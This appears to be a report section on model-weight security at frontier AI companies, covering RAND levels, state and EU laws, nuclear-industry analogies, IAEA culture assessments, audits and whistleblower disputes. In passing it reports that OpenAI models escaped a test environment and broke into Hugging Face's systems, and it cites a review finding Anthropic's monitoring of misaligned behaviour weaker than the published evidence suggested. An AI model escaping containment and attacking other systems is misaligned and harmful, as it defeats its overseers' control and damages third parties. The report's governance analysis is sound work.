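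RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No authority assigns a company a security level or stages an attack to check that the company has reached it, so each company chooses which attackers to plan for. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with novel methods or by compromising an employee. Its August 2026 risk report had similar exclusions. These exclusions resemble the reactor exemption, but Anthropic wrote them for itself, and no government agency has accepted responsibility for defending against the excluded attackers.

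Accounts differ slightly on the ratings that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026. Faisal, who attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, places OpenAI and Anthropic "at or just below" level 3, as does EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Mehta places both companies below level 3. The first version is probably more accurate, since two accounts give it in almost the same words.

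A company just short of RAND's security level 3 might lack something minor, or it might lack the controls that would stop one angry engineer from copying the model weights. Level 3 is the lowest level that RAND designed to stop insiders, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2.

Some companies are trying to hire the expertise they lack. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from US intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case. A former intelligence officer may know how a foreign service approaches a lonely researcher at a conference. But officers normally lose access to new classified reports when they leave the government, and at the company they can't order a release to be delayed.

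Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government clear some company staff to see classified intelligence, or give companies declassified summaries. Their interviewees complained that existing government warnings were sometimes irrelevant, and that too many agencies offered themselves as contacts.

### What the law required by December 2026

The European Union now has a frontier AI regulator with substantial powers, and two American states have passed laws that deal with security at frontier AI companies. Neither the EU nor either state requires a company to get a licence before it trains a model.

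| Law | Security duty | Outside oversight | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Incident reports to the state, but no routine inspections | $1 million per violation |
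| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework | Incident reports to a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal law | No general duty to secure weights | Voluntary testing agreements | None |

The EU has the strongest of these regimes, and it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Companies that follow its code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. This resembles a design basis threat, except that the regulator sets only a minimum and the company writes the rest. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is freely available to download. The AI Office doesn't stage mock break-ins, and it has no American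 intelligence to share with the mostly American companies it oversees.

California's law relies more on publicity. A company can face a penalty if it promises strong security and then neglects it, so promising little lowers that risk. The law also counts a theft of model weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a model and study it for a year without triggering that provision.

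In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration abandoned it that May. Congress has since told the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. This resembles the second of Mitch and colleagues' options, and the requirements would not apply to a company that doesn't sell to the military.

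OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The request makes sense for a company that would accept the cost of security if its rivals had to pay too. Rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow might also suit a large company.

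### Could an industry body do the job?

Months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police one another, because another accident at any plant could have threatened them all. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect and grade each site. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives of the other operators do, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

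The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this pressure. INPO criticized its management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the two top executives left in 1988. INPO seems to have understood the management problem better than the NRC, but the company acted only after the NRC had shut down its plant.

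The American electricity industry had a similar experience. According to Mitch and colleagues, its reliability council ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow the standards. The council asked for legal backing, and in 2005 Congress gave it the power to penalize companies that didn't comply.

Payment cards are a partial exception. Mitch and colleagues write that the card industry created its security standard independently, although enforcement there also depends on powers granted by government. Card networks can put pressure on a careless shop through its bank, because the shop needs to take cards. Cloud providers might have similar leverage over AI companies. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in frontier AI companies whose models run in their data centres, so they would lose money by cutting off a customer.

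Mitch and colleagues found no AI industry body large enough for the task, though they think existing groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could grow into one. The small number of frontier developers would help, since a few inspectors could get to know all of them well.

INPO had two advantages that a similar body for AI companies would lack. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could explain its mistakes to one in Georgia without losing customers. INPO's members also knew that the public would hear about a serious accident at any plant. A foreign intelligence service could steal an AI company's model weights without anyone finding out, so the company's rivals have less reason to fear its carelessness.

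## How security culture is measured and what the results show

A company can claim a strong security culture more easily than it can demonstrate one. The nuclear industry has a published method for assessing security culture, but there is little evidence that sites with good results are hard to steal from.

### The IAEA's self-assessment method

The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017) describes how a trained team of staff can study their own organization. From the 30 characteristics in the IAEA's culture model, such as vigilance, the team chooses those that appear weak from past incidents or audits. Each characteristic comes with indicators that the team adapts to the site. A study of whether staff follow procedures might use 25 to 35 indicators. The IAEA wants indicators that are hard to manipulate and that different groups interpret in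 the same way, but concedes that no indicator can reveal underlying attitudes.

For the survey, the team turns each indicator into a statement on a single topic, such as "I promptly report problems with security procedures", and staff rate it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Answers are anonymous and participation is voluntary. The IAEA warns against long surveys, ambiguous wording and questions that staff don't know enough to answer. It also recommends using only positive statements, which is questionable because an employee who ticks "agree" every time without reading gives the site 6 out of 7.

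Interviews let the team ask why people answered as they did. The IAEA favours group discussions and a loose list of questions that interviewers revise as they learn more. Interviewees will be selective about what they say if they don't trust the promise of confidentiality.

In a document review, the team reads policies, training records and incident reports, and compares what managers intended with what staff do. Repeated breaches of one rule may point to poor leadership or a failure to learn. Some documents may be classified, so the team needs to arrange access in advance.

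Assessment team members observe shift changes, drills and meetings. People behave differently when watched, so the IAEA considers that older records of behaviour are often more reliable than observations made during a well-publicized assessment.

To analyze the results, the team looks for causes that fit all the evidence. In one of the IAEA's examples, many staff disagree that their organization clearly values security. The team suspects poor communication, weak training, a small security budget, or promotions that ignore security. It then uses interviews and documents to narrow the list to communication and promotions. The team grades its findings red, yellow or green because the IAEA thinks a precise score could mislead.

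The IAEA warns that staff who assess their own employer are likely to be biased, and suggests bringing in outside experts, especially for the first few assessments. It also warns that praise from the assessment team can make an organization complacent, so a good result may weaken its security culture.

Few sites publish their results. *Security Culture and its Self-Assessment as Supplementary Tools for Nuclear Security Training* (Khripunov, Kutchesfahani and Khairul, 2016) describes an assessment of Indonesia's three research reactors in 2012–2013. The team surveyed 624 of the 1,035 employees (60%) and interviewed 128 (12%). The sample was large, but the article gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the culture was good or bad. It quotes the leader of a similar exercise at Bulgaria's Kozloduy power plant, who called the self-assessment "an excellent addition to the regular security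 training". That is the opinion of the person who ran the exercise, and it provides no evidence about theft or sabotage.

### Why a good score may not mean good security

Most employees know the right answer to the survey statement "I promptly report problems with security procedures", so a high average may show only that they remember their training. An average is also a poor way to find an insider threat. If 623 people answer 7 and one answers 1, the average is 6.99, and someone planning a theft would probably answer 7 as well.

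A manager might prefer to count incidents, but the counts are ambiguous too. Suppose staff at a site reported 40 security incidents last year and 80 this year. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Incidents last year | Share reported | Incidents this year | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff report more | 160 | 25% | 160 | 50% |
| Security is getting worse | 160 | 25% | 320 | 25% |

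If the number of incident reports doubles, the culture may have improved so that staff report more of the incidents they see, or incidents may have doubled. A manager who sees only the reports can't tell which, and one who gets a bonus for fewer reports has a reason to discourage reporting.

Staged incidents can help show whether a rise in reports reflects more incidents or better reporting. Each year the security team might secretly leave 40 cabinets unlocked and count how many of them staff report. If staff report 10 last year and 20 this year, the reporting rate has probably risen from 25% to 50%, which supports better reporting as the explanation. With only 40 tests, the estimate is rough. The true rate this year could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so this year's 80 reports could reflect between about 120 and 230 real incidents. Staff may also be more willing to report an unlocked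 cabinet than a friend who copies files.

Serious attacks are too rare for a site's record to show whether its security culture is strong. A site with a 1% chance of a theft each year has a 90% chance of a decade without one, and a careless site with a 10% yearly chance still has a 35% chance. A clean record may also make staff complacent, as *Fortifying Nuclear Security* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2025) argues from published work and three expert interviews.

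Attackers also look for the weak spot that an average hides. Kader Ibrahim and Naz recount a theft of low-enriched uranium from a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1979. A laboratory technician got past the guards by showing a driving licence with a blue background, which looked like a staff badge. The thief needed only the guards on duty to make a mistake, however good the others were.

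### Do culture scores predict anything?

The best numerical evidence concerns safety culture rather than security culture. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed a safety culture survey of 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear power sites, nearly all the sites then operating. They compared each site's scores with measures of its safety performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Sites with better scores tended to do better on some measures in the same year, but the link with later performance was less consistent.

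This is modest support for surveys. With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and one that size accounts for only 6% of the variation between sites. The direction of cause is also unclear, since staff may rate a plant's culture highly because the plant runs smoothly. The study would be hard to repeat for security, because regulators can count reactor shutdowns but not undetected thefts.

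Antonsen (2009) describes a less encouraging case, also about safety, from Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform where gas blew out of a well beneath the platform in November 2004. Antonsen compared the investigations that followed with a safety culture survey taken on the platform the year before. The survey results were largely favourable, but the investigators found widespread failures in planning, risk assessment and compliance with procedures. Although this is a single platform, and investigators who know that a well has blown out will look harder for faults, the survey gave managers no useful warning.

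The closest security case is Y-12, the Tennessee site that stores much of the US stock of weapons uranium. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the uranium storage building. The Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had responded poorly to alarms and that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. The contractors had missed the warning signs when assessing their own work, and so had the federal officials who relied on those assessments.

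Y-12 had also posted guards to make up for broken equipment, as the IAEA's indicators recommend. The inspector general thought the site depended on these guards far too much. An assessor with a checklist might have credited the site for the extra guards without asking why so much equipment needed repair.

Guards at the same site cheated on tests. In 2003 they defeated all four mock attacks in an exercise, although computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two. The inspector general later found that two guards had seen the simulations beforehand. Weeks after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of a forthcoming knowledge test, with answers, in a patrol car. A culture survey would be even easier to rig than these performance tests.

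### What company policies can show

No frontier AI company appears to have published a security culture assessment of the IAEA's kind, so outsiders have to use other evidence. The easiest to obtain is the companies' published safety policies, which set out what they promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

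A few of the criteria concern culture. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on building awareness of risk into daily work. Anthropic scored 90% on whether staff can speak up because it promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, while OpenAI scored 25% because its policy mentioned whistleblowing but did not include that protection.

These scores rate companies' written policies, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had led people to expect. Amazon scored 74% for its measures against model theft, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because it described its security in nearly three pages of detail, so the gap doesn't establish that its security is better. The scores are also for 2025 policies, and Anthropic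 has since replaced its own.

Policies are still worth reading because staff and regulators can hold the company to its written promises. If a policy promises anonymous reporting, an assessor should then ask how many people have used it and what happened to them.

### Warnings from staff

Employees can describe what a security policy leaves out. In November 2026, Reuters interviewed five people familiar with security at OpenAI for a report that AsiaOne republished as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said staff had been raising concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about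 security.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate stores with strict controls. It has also restricted access to some research documents. According to one of the sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

Five people who chose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample, and unhappy employees may be more willing to talk. But some of their claims are specific enough to check. For example, an auditor could count how many people can open each sensitive project and how many of them need that access.

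In October federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI said its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job", while former employees saw the case as confirming their warnings. As with the incident reports, both could be right, because OpenAI found this recorder but nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it has missed.

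The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports a case that tests security culture more directly. Two employees emailed executives about weak security around model testing, months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. One of the IAEA's indicators is that leaders act on staff concerns or explain why they have not. The executives did give an explanation, but it was that testing had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems people report.

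### Outside reviewers and withheld evidence

An outside reviewer can compare a company's promises with its private records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit and recommends that auditors examine the whole company rather than a single model.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Access to models, selected documents, interviews with key staff |
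| 2 | Months or more | Internal decision records, past incidents, interviews across several departments |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough access to detect deliberate deception by the company |

A January 2026 paper describes the first of four audit levels as the peak of current practice, the second as expected to become possible that year, and the upper two as not yet feasible. Auditors examine culture mainly at the second level, where they can ask staff how managers really make decisions. If interviews reveal a habit of cutting corners, that may help auditors decide where to look for technical faults. Even then, they might catch honest mistakes but would be less likely to catch fraud.

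Two recent reviews show how much an assessment depends on access to unpublished evidence, although both concern the risks of AI models rather than theft. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that its models might act against their developers' wishes, among other risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

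Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither. It was less open with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR had much deeper access this time and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. This is a legitimate reason, and nuclear sites also withhold information about their weaknesses. But a nuclear regulator can read the full file, while the public has to trust METR's summary.

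METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A culture assessment could do the same, so readers would know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

### Whether staff can speak freely

Surveys, interviews and incident reports depend on people being willing to give bad news. The IAEA's indicators include whether staff feel safe from reprisal when they report errors and whether they can raise concerns outside their chain of command.

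OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, has cast doubt on that willingness. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts on 9 October. OpenAI gave few details, but said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

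The researchers say OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

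Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule, since a security culture requires people to protect secrets. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. If 160 incidents occur each year and fear cuts the reporting rate from 50% to 25%, reports fall from 80 to 40, and managers may think security has improved.

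American nuclear workers can take a safety concern to the NRC, and federal law forbids their employer from punishing them for it. California's SB 53 gives some AI staff similar protection when they report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people within the company. METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company, so employees need clear written permission from the company to speak to METR's reviewers.

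### What a credible assessment would need

A frontier AI company could start with the IAEA's method, but people whose jobs don't depend on the company's managers should run the assessment. These assessors should choose whom to interview, include people who have recently left, and keep the raw answers away from the company. They should also take care to protect anonymity, because a manager may be able to identify everyone in a team of four if a survey asks for each person's team, seniority and years of service.

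The assessors should also trace real security concerns from report to outcome. If staff raised 80 concerns last year, the assessors could pick 20 at random and find out who received each one, how long a decision took, and whether anyone fixed the problem. They should add any concern that delayed a release, or that managers rejected to avoid a delay, because those show how the company acts when security conflicts with its release schedule. They would also need to ask staff about concerns that were never officially recorded, since a company with a poor culture may record few.

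Unannounced tests would provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A tester might ask a researcher for access to model weights with a plausible excuse, or switch off an access log and see how long staff take to notice. Testers should vary the tests and keep them secret from the managers of the departments they test, given what happened at Y-12.

The published version should state how many people were invited, how many answered, and where the assessors mainly disagreed. It can leave out weaknesses that would help a thief if the assessors, rather than the company, describe what was left out. The company's board should see everything, including the warnings its executives rejected.
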